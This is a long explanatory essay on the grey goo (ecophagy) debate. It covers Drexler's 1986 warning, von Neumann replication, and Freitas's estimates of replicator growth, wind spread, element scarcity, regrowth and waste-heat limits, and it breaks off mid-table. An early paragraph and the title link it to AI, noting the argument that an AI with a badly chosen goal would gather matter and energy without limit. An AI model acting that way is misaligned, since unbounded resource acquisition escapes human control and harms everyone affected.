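# Grey Goo and Ecophagy: The Debate over Runaway Replicators and What It Says about AI

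## What grey goo is and what Drexler warned of in 1986

Grey goo (spelled "gray goo" in American English) is a hypothetical catastrophe in which microscopic machines that copy themselves escape human control and consume living matter as raw material until the biosphere is gone. The idea reached the public in 1986 through *Engines Of Creation*, in which the American engineer Eric Drexler described the prospects for nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom, and spent a few paragraphs on this danger. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) considered "global ecophagy" the more proper name. Ecophagy, from the Greek words for "house" and "eat", is the consumption of the living environment by replicating machines. Nobody has built such a machine, and the debate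 is about whether anybody could, whether anybody would have a reason to, and how fast the machines would spread.

Some writers on artificial intelligence have since argued that an AI system with a badly chosen goal would, like the replicators, gather matter and energy without limit. One way to judge that claim is to look at how the claim about replicators fared. The details of the 1986 argument matter for this comparison, because the popular version of grey goo differs from it in several ways.

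### Self-replication before Drexler

A self-replicator is a system, such as a bacterium, that makes complete copies of itself without step-by-step outside help.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could, in principle, build a copy of itself. If the machine must carry a full plan of itself to do this, the plan seems to need a plan of the plan inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by separating the plan from the machinery and using the plan twice. A constructor reads it as instructions and builds a new body. A copier then duplicates the plan without interpreting it, and the new body receives the duplicate. Biologists found in the following years that cells work in the same way. Ribosomes read the genetic message to build proteins, while other machinery copies the DNA letter by letter.

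Von Neumann's interest was mainly logical. The physicist Freeman Dyson considered the practical consequences in a 1972 lecture, quoted at length in Freitas and Merkle's survey of machine replication, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" which, given the right program, would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He thought it could end economic scarcity but that, used unwisely, it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Dyson assumed that people would always control the programs and their execution, so the disaster he described would result from people's bad choices rather than from runaway machines.

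Fiction had described this loss of control before Drexler. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories once run by a wartime institute keeps stripping the planet of minerals after the war because the survivors have no way to tell it to stop. Each factory keeps to its own district, but the network as a whole has no boundary. Freitas and Merkle list writers in every decade from the 1910s onwards who feared that self-replicating machines might run out of control or displace biological life. Drexler added a molecular-scale mechanism and numerical estimates.

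### The assembler

Drexler's argument starts from the molecular machines that cells already contain. The ribosome, a cluster of protein and RNA, reads a genetic message and joins amino acids in the order it specifies. Drexler expected biochemists to learn to design new proteins, then use protein machines to build machines from tougher materials, and eventually build what he called an assembler. This programmable molecular machine would hold a workpiece and bond atoms or small molecules to it, a few at a time, at chosen places.

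In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble about in a flask and react wherever they happen to meet, so a chemist who wants to replace one particular hydrogen atom out of a hundred on the surface of a large molecule cannot steer the reagent to it. An assembler's arm would guide the reagent to that atom. Drexler reasoned that because such a machine could put atoms into almost any stable pattern, it could build nearly everything that natural law permits, including another assembler.

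Drexler answered the standard doubts mostly by pointing to biology. Heat makes molecules jitter, but the DNA-copying machinery in some cells makes less than one error in a hundred billion operations because it proofreads its work. Radiation breaks bonds, but cells repair themselves for years. He also argued that assemblers could be useful even though evolution has not produced them, because evolution proceeds by small changes and cannot shut down a working system of DNA, RNA and ribosomes to install a different one. These replies make a good case that molecular machines can work, since living things run on them, but a weaker case for a machine that can place atoms in almost any arrangement, because no cell does that. Drexler expected the new technology to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, and forty years have passed without an assembler.

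Drexler described the machine in chapter 4, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. An assembler of about a million atoms looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a tape and turns its instructions into movements of the arm. The tape is a chain molecule whose bumps encode instructions as holes do in punched paper. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material. Because the arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, it could move a million times a second as easily as a person moves an arm about once a minute.

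To copy itself, the assembler also needs materials, energy and instructions, so Drexler added a tape, a tape reader, several more arms, chemical processors and a simple computer. The tape carries instructions for building all of these and for copying the tape, which is a molecular version of von Neumann's scheme. The parts come to less than 150 million atoms. Drexler rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error, and ignored the time the extra arms would save. At a million atoms a second, the system copies itself in a thousand seconds, or just under seventeen minutes. This is about as fast as the fastest bacteria, whose generation time Freitas gives as 15 to 20 minutes.

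### The bottle of chemicals

Drexler then asks the reader to imagine one such replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. If it alone did the building, it would make thirty-six copies in ten hours. But every copy also builds copies, so the population grows exponentially, doubling every thousand seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, which produces 2 to the power 36, or about 68.7 billion, replicators. This agrees with Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion".

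According to the passage, the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, more than the Earth in less than two days, and more than the Sun and all the planets together four hours after that. Readers can check these claims by estimating the mass of one replicator. A replicator of a billion atoms, averaging the mass of carbon, would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms.

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Number of replicators | Total mass |
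|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 milligrams |
| 15.6 hours | 56 | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 kilograms |
| 18.3 hours | 66 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38.3 hours | 138 | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ kilograms (the Earth: 6 × 10²⁴) |
| 43.6 hours | 157 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 3.7 × 10³⁰ kilograms (the Sun: 2 × 10³⁰) |

The arithmetic is correct except for one small error. The solar system has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so growing from one to the other takes a little over eighteen doublings, or five hours rather than four. The total is still less than two days.

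The lower rows could not happen, and Drexler ends the sentence by noting that the bottle would have run dry long before. Even if every gram of the kilogram of chemicals in a one-litre bottle ended up in a replicator, the bottle would be empty after about fifteen and a half hours. The thousand-second copying time would then no longer matter, because there would be no material left to copy with. Drexler gave the general rule that replicators multiply exponentially until something restrains them, such as a lack of room or resources. Bacteria have been able to double at this pace for billions of years without coming to outweigh the Earth.

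So the passage is about limits as much as growth, although people who quote it tend to end the quotation at the Sun and planets. It also shows why exponential growth is hard to catch early. After ten hours, the 68 billion replicators have used about a millionth of the litre. They use the rest in the next five and a half hours, and half of it in the last seventeen minutes.

Drexler's thousand seconds is a doubling time. Freitas and others often give the replication time, τ, instead. This is the time constant of growth, the time in which a continuously growing population multiplies by about 2.7. The population doubles in about 0.7 τ, so a doubling time of 1,000 seconds corresponds to a τ of roughly 1,440 seconds.

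### From the bottle to the biosphere

The replicator in the bottle could not destroy a garden, let alone the biosphere, because it needs fuel and prepared molecules from the liquid around it and stops outside that liquid. Freitas and Merkle present a related design, also of about a billion atoms, with the same dependence. It absorbs what it needs from a "special chemical bath" and does all its building in an inner space sealed off from the liquid.

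Grey goo needs something else: a free-range replicator, that is, a self-replicator that can live off unprepared natural surroundings. Freitas and Merkle quote a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, of the five capabilities that such a device would have to fit into one small package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
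- a shell, thin but able to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them;
- metabolism, to break down whatever chemicals it meets into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machinery.

Drexler's bottle replicator has blueprints and fabrication machinery. It needs only simple chemical processing, because somebody has chosen its chemicals. It cannot move itself and needs no shell against the weather. A nanofactory, the fixed, desktop-sized machine with molecular-scale parts that Drexler later favoured, has even less in common with grey goo, because its tiny fabricators stop working once they leave the factory.

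Living matter would be the natural target for a replicator loose in the environment because it could supply both material and fuel. Designers of nanomachines have mostly planned to build them from carbon, in stiff, diamond-like frameworks. Freitas estimates that carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living things by weight but only about 0.03 per cent of the rocks in the Earth's crust. He calls organisms "environmental carbon accumulators" and describes biomass as an ore. Rocks also hold very little energy that a small machine could use, whereas plant and animal tissue releases energy when it is broken down.

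### The warning as four premises

Drexler gives the warning in chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction". It rests on four premises, though he did not present it as a formal argument, and a person can accept some premises and reject others.

1. Machines can outdo organisms.
2. The machines can feed on natural matter.
3. They would spread faster than anyone could respond.
4. A laboratory accident could start the process.

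**The first premise is that machines can outdo organisms.** Most of the support is in chapter 1. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook. Machines built by assemblers would be made of harder materials and, depending on the design, could tolerate acid, vacuum or baking. Drexler adds that alloy steel is ten times stronger than bone, copper wires carry signals a million times faster than nerves, and jets outfly falcons. In chapter 11 he applies the premise to competition for living space. He argues that "plants" with "leaves" no better than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the ground with foliage that nothing can eat.

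The comparisons are fair, but each covers only one function. A jet is faster than a falcon, but it cannot feed itself, repair a torn wing or produce another jet. An organism does all of these things in one body, using materials it finds around it. The comparisons don't show whether engineered replicators could outperform organisms at all of these functions together.

The second premise is that the machines can feed on natural matter. The replicators of chapter 4 live on prepared chemicals in a bottle, but chapter 11 describes "tough omnivorous 'bacteria'" that could out-compete real ones. The closest the book comes to an argument for "omnivorous" is the disassembler of chapter 1, a machine that takes objects apart a few atoms at a time and records where each atom was. Drexler reasons that molecular tools should be able to take anything apart, since enzymes, acids and other reactive chemicals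 can break bonds and nothing is absolutely immune to corrosion. That seems right for a laboratory instrument with an outside power supply. A free-range replicator must also gain more energy than it spends and sort a jumble of unfamiliar molecules, all while drifting in the open. The book gives no design for such a machine.

**Premise 3: they would spread faster than anyone could respond.** The omnivorous replicators would travel on the wind "like blowing pollen", copy themselves quickly and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Chapter 11 gives no calculation for this timescale. Drexler seems to have applied the bottle arithmetic to the whole planet, where replicators would first have to reach food scattered over continents. Freitas did the missing calculation in 2000. Drexler compares the replicators with viruses and fruit flies, which people already struggle to control. He says the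 replicators could easily be too tough, small and quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", a condition that retellings often drop. The premise therefore described an unprepared world, and Drexler wrote much of the rest of the book's last part to urge people to prepare.

**Premise 4: a laboratory accident could start the process.** The best-known sentence of the warning is "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Drexler does not specify there what kind of accident he means or how likely one is, and he does not mention a laboratory, though people tend to remember the sentence as saying more. Freitas ends his quotation from Drexler with a sentence saying that grey goo "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". That sentence is not in chapter 11. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written it in a magazine essay that spring, after quoting the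 same passage from Drexler.

Drexler did think that the starting point could be very small. He wrote that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take a great deal of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, while a single speck of ordinary elements would be enough if it could replicate. But a speck of the bottle replicator would do nothing. An accident would matter only if somebody had already built a machine that could survive outdoors, or one that was a small step away from it. So premise 4 depends on premise 2, and on somebody having had a reason to build such a machine.

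Drexler took the name "gray goo" from people who already followed nanotechnology, and said the replicators need not be grey or gooey. He liked the name because it conveys that replicators able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass, and that being superior in the evolutionary sense "need not make them valuable".

The passage on grey goo fills only a few paragraphs in the eleventh of the fifteen chapters of *Engines of Creation*, which also covers subjects such as medicine, spaceflight and better ways of settling factual disputes. The same chapter goes on to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and what governments might do with either technology, and it spends longer on governments than on grey goo. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) complained that popular culture had simplified and sensationalised his ideas until nanotechnology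 seemed to be all about bug-like machines that "would inevitably run amok", a claim his original text had not made.

### The defences Drexler proposed

Freitas and Merkle credit the 1986 book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. The simplest safeguard is to build replicators that can work only where people want them. Drexler recalled in 2006 that he had explained in *Engines* why sensibly designed machines would "use and require specially prepared materials" and so be "useful but harmless". The bottle replicator, for example, would run out of materials if it spilled on the floor. This safeguard removes premise 2 by design, and a machine that works on pure, prepared feedstock is also easier to build than one that must cope with leaves and mud. However, it does not stop a designer from deliberately building a machine that can use leaves and mud.

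For wider use of the technology, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, machines that can make only certain things. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, describes how such a scheme might work. Regulators would sort nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose manufacturing systems could make it cheaply and in quantity. Products could range from supercomputers to running shoes, and ordinary customers would have no motive to break the safety rules because the goods they wanted would be plentiful and legal.

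Researchers would still need to experiment with assemblers that had no such limits. Drexler imagined them doing this in sealed assembler laboratories about the size of a thumb. A scientist could send instructions in and get information out, but no matter could leave, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. To guard against faults, he relied on redundancy, in which several copies of a part or program check one another so that one failure does no harm. Replication errors matter because a machine that copies itself with small mistakes can evolve over many generations, and evolution might undo a designer's safeguard.

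These measures restrain only people who accept them. To protect against everyone else, Drexler proposed active shields, which are defensive nanomachines spread through the environment to recognise and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. The shields would have to be in place before the first dangerous replicator appeared, because exponential growth would leave too little time to build them afterwards. He doubted that a worldwide ban on the technology would hold, and he feared that countries that obeyed it would lose the lead to those that did not. He therefore wanted the democracies to cooperate in developing assemblers first and to use their lead to build shields.

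## How fast self-replicating machines could grow and spread

The time such shields would have to act depends on how fast replicators could multiply and spread. Freitas first assumed that nothing held the replicators back and calculated that they could consume the whole biosphere in about two hours. He then considered how they would be slowed by crowding, travel distances, shortages of particular elements, plant regrowth, and the heat released by their chemical reactions. He considered heat the tightest of these limits.

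### Why living matter is the likely food

Carbon is easy to find, but a replicator also needs energy. In Freitas's inventory, living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. Seawater holds some 35 times as much, coal 10 to 20 times as much, and carbonate rocks nearly 10,000 times as much. The carbon in carbonate rock and in dissolved carbon dioxide has already combined with oxygen, so a machine cannot burn it. Coal burns, but most of it lies underground, where oxygen is scarce.

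Freitas also considered other power sources for a machine buried in ordinary rock. Natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre of rock, and the Earth's internal heat yields a few millionths. Nanomachine designs typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machine, so a replicator in rock would have to collect power from a volume tens of billions of times its own.

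Living matter would supply replicators with both carbon and energy. A typical square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of it, with roughly 10 megajoules of recoverable energy per kilogram. The total of 100 megajoules is about as much energy as the visible sunlight that falls on that square metre in ten cloudless eight-hour days. Oxygen would not run short, because burning a mass of glucose equal to the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

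All this assumes machines built mainly from carbon. Sapphire, which is aluminium oxide, is another candidate material. A sapphire replicator would gain little aluminium by consuming organisms, because the metal makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust but only a ten-millionth of the human body.

Even machines made of carbon might run out of fuel before they run out of carbon. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that ordinary designs would release about 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of replicator built. If living matter supplies 10 megajoules per kilogram, a replicator would have to consume at least 10 kilograms of it to build one kilogram of machine, although a little over 4 kilograms would supply enough carbon. On these figures, less than half of the biosphere's carbon could end up in machines unless they also used sunlight. The rest would go into the air as carbon dioxide,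 so the shortage of fuel would limit the amount of goo but wouldn't save the plants and animals.

### The growth formula

A population of replicators that never runs short of anything grows according to the formula

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, M is the mass after a time t, and τ is the replication time. Rearranging it gives the time needed to grow from one mass to another:

t = τ × ln(M / M₀)

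Freitas calculates how long a single replicator of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms would take to convert all the carbon in living things, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, into replicators. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the conversion takes 76 replication times, or about 109 doublings. If the replication time τ is 100 seconds, the conversion takes 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

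Because of the logarithm, the time depends very little on the starting mass of replicators or the amount of food. Starting with a full gram of replicators, some 600 trillion times as much, would still take 42 replication times. The weak dependence on food matters because Freitas's figure for biomass now looks too high. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies into a census of all life and estimated the total at about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. Even the top of its 1.7-fold uncertainty range, about 935 billion tonnes, is below his 1,100 billion. Part of the gap may come from microbes. Freitas thought that bacteria might make up nearly half of all biomass, but the census estimate is about 15 per cent, partly because later sampling found far fewer cells beneath the seabed.

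Plants, at about 450 billion tonnes, are the best-measured part of the total. *The global distribution and drivers of wood density* gives a newer estimate of 374 billion tonnes for trees alone, within the range of 354 to 445 billion from earlier methods. The lower total is therefore probably about right, but halving the biomass shortens the conversion by only 0.7 τ, or 70 seconds out of two hours.

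In the census, land holds about 470 billion tonnes of the carbon in living things and the sea only about 6 billion, so replicators would have to feed mainly on land. Most of the rest is in microbes deep underground, where replicators feeding at the surface could not reach it. About 70 per cent of plant biomass is stems and trunks, so a replicator that could not digest wood would miss most of its food.

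### Where the hundred seconds comes from

Growth time is proportional to replication time, though not to the masses, so a replicator that copies itself ten times more slowly takes ten times as long to reach the same total mass. Freitas based his estimate of the replication time on a molecular arm from Drexler's 1992 technical book *Nanosystems*. The arm contains 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip moves at one centimetre a second through arcs of ten nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), which allows a million placements a second.

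Freitas estimates that a replicator with two such arms and a simple computer would need at least about 70 million atoms. One arm placing one atom at a time would take 70 seconds to place them all, and two arms would take 35. Freitas rounds this up to a minimum of about 100 seconds. The replicator copies itself faster than Drexler's billion-atom machine of 1986 mainly because it is much smaller. Its mass is close to that of the smallest cells that biologists think could live independently.

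The estimate counts the time needed to put atoms in place, but does not separately list the time needed to find food, break it down and sort the pieces. Freitas says it is hard to imagine a much simpler machine that could digest every kind of living matter, so 70 million atoms is better read as a lower limit than a typical size. A replication time of a hundred seconds is likewise close to the best case.

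Freitas also considers moving the arms a hundred times faster, which might cut τ to one second and the whole conversion to 76 seconds. But faster arms waste far more energy, and the heat makes them less accurate. In one of his examples, a tiny force sensor gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature, 3 per cent at 500 kelvin (about 230°C) and 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin. Freitas calls the one-second figure "probably unachievable". Hal Finney, a computer programmer who thanked him for bringing hard numbers to the debate, called the 76 seconds one of the paper's "more extravagant extrapolations" in a mailing-list message, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). The two-hour figure deserves some of the same caution, since it also leaves out heat and distance.

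### How fast living things double

Bacteria are the only self-replicators of roughly this size whose speed anyone has measured. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in as little as 9.4 minutes, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*, which is faster than the 15 to 20 minutes that Freitas allowed. *Draft Genome Sequence of the Fast-Growing Marine Bacterium Vibrio natriegens* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2013) cites 9.8 minutes, and *Ploidy in Vibrio natriegens* (Brück, Wasser and Soppa, 2023) gives about 12 to 14. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis needs 24 hours even under the best conditions, according to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*.

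The table puts these speeds into the growth formula. For simplicity, every row starts from the mass of Freitas's replicator, although real bacteria are heavier and would need somewhat fewer doublings.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Time for 109 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's replicator, τ = 1 second | 0.7 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Freitas's replicator, τ = 100 seconds | 69 seconds | 2.1 hours |
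| *Vibrio natriegens* | 9.4 minutes | 17 hours |
| Drexler's replicator of 1986 | 16.7 minutes | 30 hours |
| *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium | 20 minutes | 36 hours |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 24 hours | 109 days |

Freitas's machine, which would copy itself in a hundred seconds, would be about eight times as fast as the fastest known bacterium. That bacterium already copies itself in less time than Drexler's older figure of a thousand seconds, so replication at the speed Drexler described is possible.

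However, they show it only for cells in good conditions. *Vibrio natriegens* reaches its record in a rich broth, with the salts it needs, and it grows best at 37°C. Freitas says fast-growing bacteria differ from his replicators because they digest only certain kinds of living matter and need the right temperature and acidity, whereas his replicators would eat everything. But Wang and colleagues describe *Vibrio natriegens* as able to live on a wide variety of organic substances, and it still has not consumed the salt marshes where it lives. The right-hand column is therefore a poor guide to what replicators do outdoors, where their growth is limited.

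### Waiting, crowding and breaking down

The formula assumes that every part of a new replicator starts work as soon as it is finished. Freitas thinks most designers would choose a simpler machine that starts copying only once it is complete. If each copy takes 100 seconds, the population then doubles every 100 seconds, and 109 doublings take three hours instead of two, so the delay hardly restrains growth. Bacteria avoid part of this delay by overlapping their rounds of DNA copying. Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* that *Escherichia coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA but can divide every 20 minutes, because it starts the next round before the last one has finished.

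Crowding can greatly slow this growth. Suppose identical square machines sit on a flat surface, each placing its copies in the spaces next to it. The machines in the middle are soon surrounded and have no room for more copies. Only those at the edge can keep copying, and the edge grows much more slowly than the area inside it. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a formula for one such layout, in which the population after n rounds of copying is 2n² − 6n + 8. After four rounds this gives 16 machines, the same as doubling every round. After five it gives 28, where doubling would give 32. After a hundred it gives 19,408, where doubling would give more than 10³⁰.

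Crowding ends exponential growth within a few generations in a patch of replicators that cannot scatter, whatever their replication time. Replicators that drift or crawl apart can avoid this, and so can a population that starts from many well-separated places. Growth also slows and finally stops as food runs low, producing the S-shaped curve that ecologists use for animal populations.

Breakdowns also slow growth. In the population equations that Freitas and Merkle borrow from ecology, the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. If replicators make fewer than one copy on average before they wear out or are destroyed, their population shrinks, even if each copy takes only 100 seconds. Nobody knows how long such machines would last in rain and sunlight, so nobody can say how much breakdowns would slow their growth.

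### Spreading on the wind

Distance would limit an accident much more firmly, because the replicators' food is spread across the planet and they cannot eat what they have not reached. Freitas assumes that single machines, too small to fly far under their own power, would drift at about the average wind speed, 10 metres a second. At that speed, they would travel at most 76 kilometres in the 7,600 seconds that the formula gives for consuming the biosphere. A circle of that radius covers less than 0.004 per cent of the Earth's surface.

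Starting from one place, the replicators must reach the opposite side of the globe. If v is their speed, A the area of the Earth's surface and N the number of places where they start, the minimum time is roughly

t = √(A / N) / v

For a single site this comes to about 26 days, which Freitas rounds to 30. Increasing the number of sites a hundredfold cuts the time to a tenth.

| Release sites | Distance between neighbouring sites | Minimum time to spread |
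|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 30 days |
| 100 | 2,000 km | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 200 km | 6 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 20 km | 40 minutes |

These are minimum times, because the wind does not carry every speck by the shortest route or set it down on something edible, and most of the world's surface is ocean, with very little food in it. But Freitas allows that very sophisticated replicators might clump together into larger flying bodies and reach 100 to 1,000 metres a second. Machines that could not travel by air would take much longer than the times in the table.

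Distance stops mattering only when somebody spreads the replicators on purpose. With about 90,000 evenly spaced release sites, the spreading time drops to two hours. Freitas imagines fast aircraft scattering the starting machines around the world. The laboratory accident that people usually associate with grey goo would normally begin in one place, so if the replicators simply blew about like pollen, they would take longer to spread than Drexler's "matter of days". A planned release at a hundred sites could fit his estimate.

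### Scarce elements

A replicator made only of carbon would be hard to design. Freitas compared the elements in three components from published designs (a fine-motion controller, a gas pump and a gear) with those in the human body and the Earth's crust. If an element is ten times as concentrated in a machine as in its food, the machine must process ten times as much food, and replication takes ten times as long.

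A shortage of sulphur would slow copying the most. Sulphur makes up about 4 to 8 per cent of the components by weight but only about 0.2 per cent of living tissue, so copying would take 19 to 41 times as long. Fluorine could slow it up to 26-fold, nitrogen up to 19-fold and phosphorus up to 13-fold. With the 41-fold delay, the two-hour conversion would take about three and a half days. A lack of iron limits plankton growth in the open ocean in a similar way.

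Sulphur would limit how many replicators could be built as well as how fast. By Freitas's figures, all the living matter on Earth contains only enough sulphur for about a tenth of the replicators that its carbon could supply. To use all the carbon, the machines would have to take the rest of the sulphur from soil and rock. As with fuel, the shortage could reduce the final amount of goo without sparing more life, since the replicators might destroy a great deal of tissue to collect its sulphur.

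A designer could avoid the worst of this by choosing different materials. The motion controller is more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and Freitas thinks a replicator made almost entirely from those four elements would be very difficult but possible in theory. But the controller also has the highest nitrogen content of the three components, about 25 per cent, so a replicator that resembled it would run short of nitrogen instead of sulphur unless it could use the nitrogen in the air. Scarcity would probably lengthen replication from hours to days. That matters for a release at thousands of sites, but replicators released at a single site would still take longer than that to spread on the wind.

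Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a simpler machine that avoided the problem by eating only one kind of material. His main example is a replicator that lives on tyre rubber and the tar in asphalt. Its food would be uniform and rich in energy, and cars, lorries and aircraft would carry it from place to place. Cotton, polyester, wire insulation and paper money might also serve as food. The world's road asphalt is only about 0.6 per cent of his figure for global biomass, so such a machine would ruin the roads without threatening the biosphere. Regular inspection and cleaning might stop it.

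### Regrowth

Plants would meanwhile be growing back. Freitas reasoned that as replicators destroyed vegetation, carbon dioxide would build up in the air and might make the surviving plants grow faster, though he noted that experiments on this effect had given conflicting results. His low estimate of the recovery was about 2 × 10¹³ kilograms of new biomass a year, based on the carbon that forests and oceans were already absorbing. His high estimate was the whole world's annual plant growth, about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. Replicators would therefore have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of global biomass a year to overwhelm natural recovery.

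Plant regrowth would not hold back fast replicators. With a replication time of 100 seconds, a population of about 360,000 tonnes would already be eating as fast as all the world's plants grow. That is less than a millionth of its final mass, which the formula predicts it would reach in another 25 minutes. Regrowth can hold back replicators only if something else has already slowed their spread to years, as with machines that limit their activity to avoid giving off noticeable heat.

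Even there, the low estimate may be generous. It assumes that carbon absorbed by nature becomes living matter, but recent measurements suggest that most of it does not. Bar-On, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent gains in global terrestrial carbon stocks*, found that the land took up about 35 billion tonnes of carbon between 1992 and 2019, while the carbon in living things there changed by only about 1 billion, give or take 7 billion. The rest went into dead matter, such as soils, sediments and buried waste. People were still clearing forests during those years, so the small net change does not show how fast plants could recover if left alone.

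A slow consumer can also prevent regrowth by occupying the land it has cleared, as humans have done for thousands of years. *Humans have depleted global terrestrial carbon stocks by a quarter* (Ganzenmüller, Obermeier et al., 2025) estimates that the world's vegetation and soils hold 344 billion tonnes less carbon than they could, mainly because of changes in land use. Much of the affected land is now used for crops or grazing, which keeps forest from returning. Replicators that stayed on the ground they had stripped would block regrowth in the same way, so they could destroy the biosphere even if they consumed it more slowly than Freitas's threshold requires.

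## Waste heat as the limit on speed

Replicators that lived on plants and animals would give off heat, as a fire does, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If the replicators worked too fast, they would burn or boil their own food. The rate at which the Earth can radiate waste heat at a given temperature therefore limits the speed of ecophagy. Freitas called this the "ecophagic thermal pollution limit", and a shorter name is the heat limit.

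The cap depends on how much heat the Earth can shed and how much heat the replicators give off for each kilogram they build. Simple physics gives a fair estimate of how much the Earth can shed. Nobody has measured the heat per kilogram, because nobody has built a replicator, and most of the dispute over Freitas's result is about that number.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

Every warm object radiates energy. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero and has water freezing at 273. The Earth's temperature holds steady when the planet radiates as much power as it takes in. With replicators at work it takes in their waste heat as well as sunlight, so

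P_sun + P_rep = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

The left-hand side contains the power of the absorbed sunlight and of the replicators' waste heat. On the right, R is the Earth's radius (6.37 × 10⁶ metres), σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and T is the average surface temperature. The emissivity, ε, measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Freitas chose 0.97, the value for soot, so the Earth sheds heat almost as well as a perfect radiator would. The right-hand side then equals 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts.

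Freitas puts the sunlight at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Without replicators, the equation gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8°C. Rearranging it gives the heat that replicators can release if the Earth is to stay at any chosen temperature:

P_rep = 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷

At 285 K, four degrees warmer, the allowance is about 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times the power people were generating in 2000, on Freitas's figures. Because radiated heat grows with the fourth power of temperature, the allowance rises steeply, to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts at 300 K and 3.7 × 10¹⁷ watts at 373 K, the boiling point of water.

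The equation treats the Earth as a bare, dark ball. It omits the reflection of sunlight by clouds and ice, which makes the result too warm, and the greenhouse effect, which makes it too cold. The two errors partly cancel, so 281 K is not far below the real average of about 288 K.

Researchers use the same kind of balance to ask how far human industry could grow. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) takes the boiling point of water as the limit for human energy use. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Balbi and Lingam calculated that if energy use kept growing by about 1 per cent a year, waste heat could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. At that rate, energy use doubles every 70 years. Freitas's replicators double every 69 seconds, so with food all around them they would reach the heat limit in less than two hours.

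### From the heat limit to twenty months

The dissipated energy is the heat released per kilogram of replicator built, measured in megajoules (MJ). Freitas used Drexler's figure of 100 MJ/kg, which was for building carbon-rich materials by methods not specially designed to save energy.

Freitas then considered the end of the process. He supposed that the replicators had already converted half of the biosphere and were copying themselves one last time, using up the other half. The population is largest at this stage, so the last round of copying releases the most heat and has to be the slowest. The shortest time it can take is the heat released, E, divided by the allowance:

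t_last = E / P_rep

Freitas calculated E by multiplying the energy dissipated per kilogram by the mass of the whole biosphere, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. To keep warming to 4°C, the replicators can release at most 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts, so the last round takes at least 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months. The paper's abstract rounds this to "~20 months". Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would immediately notice a warming of about that size.

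The table gives his results for three temperatures and four values of the dissipated energy, with the heat allowance added.

| Average temperature | Heat allowance | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 5 × 10⁴ s (14 hours) | 5 × 10⁵ s (6 days) | 5 × 10⁶ s (8 weeks) | 5 × 10⁷ s (19 months) |
| 300 K (27°C) | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ W | 10⁴ s (3 hours) | 10⁵ s (28 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) | 10⁷ s (4 months) |
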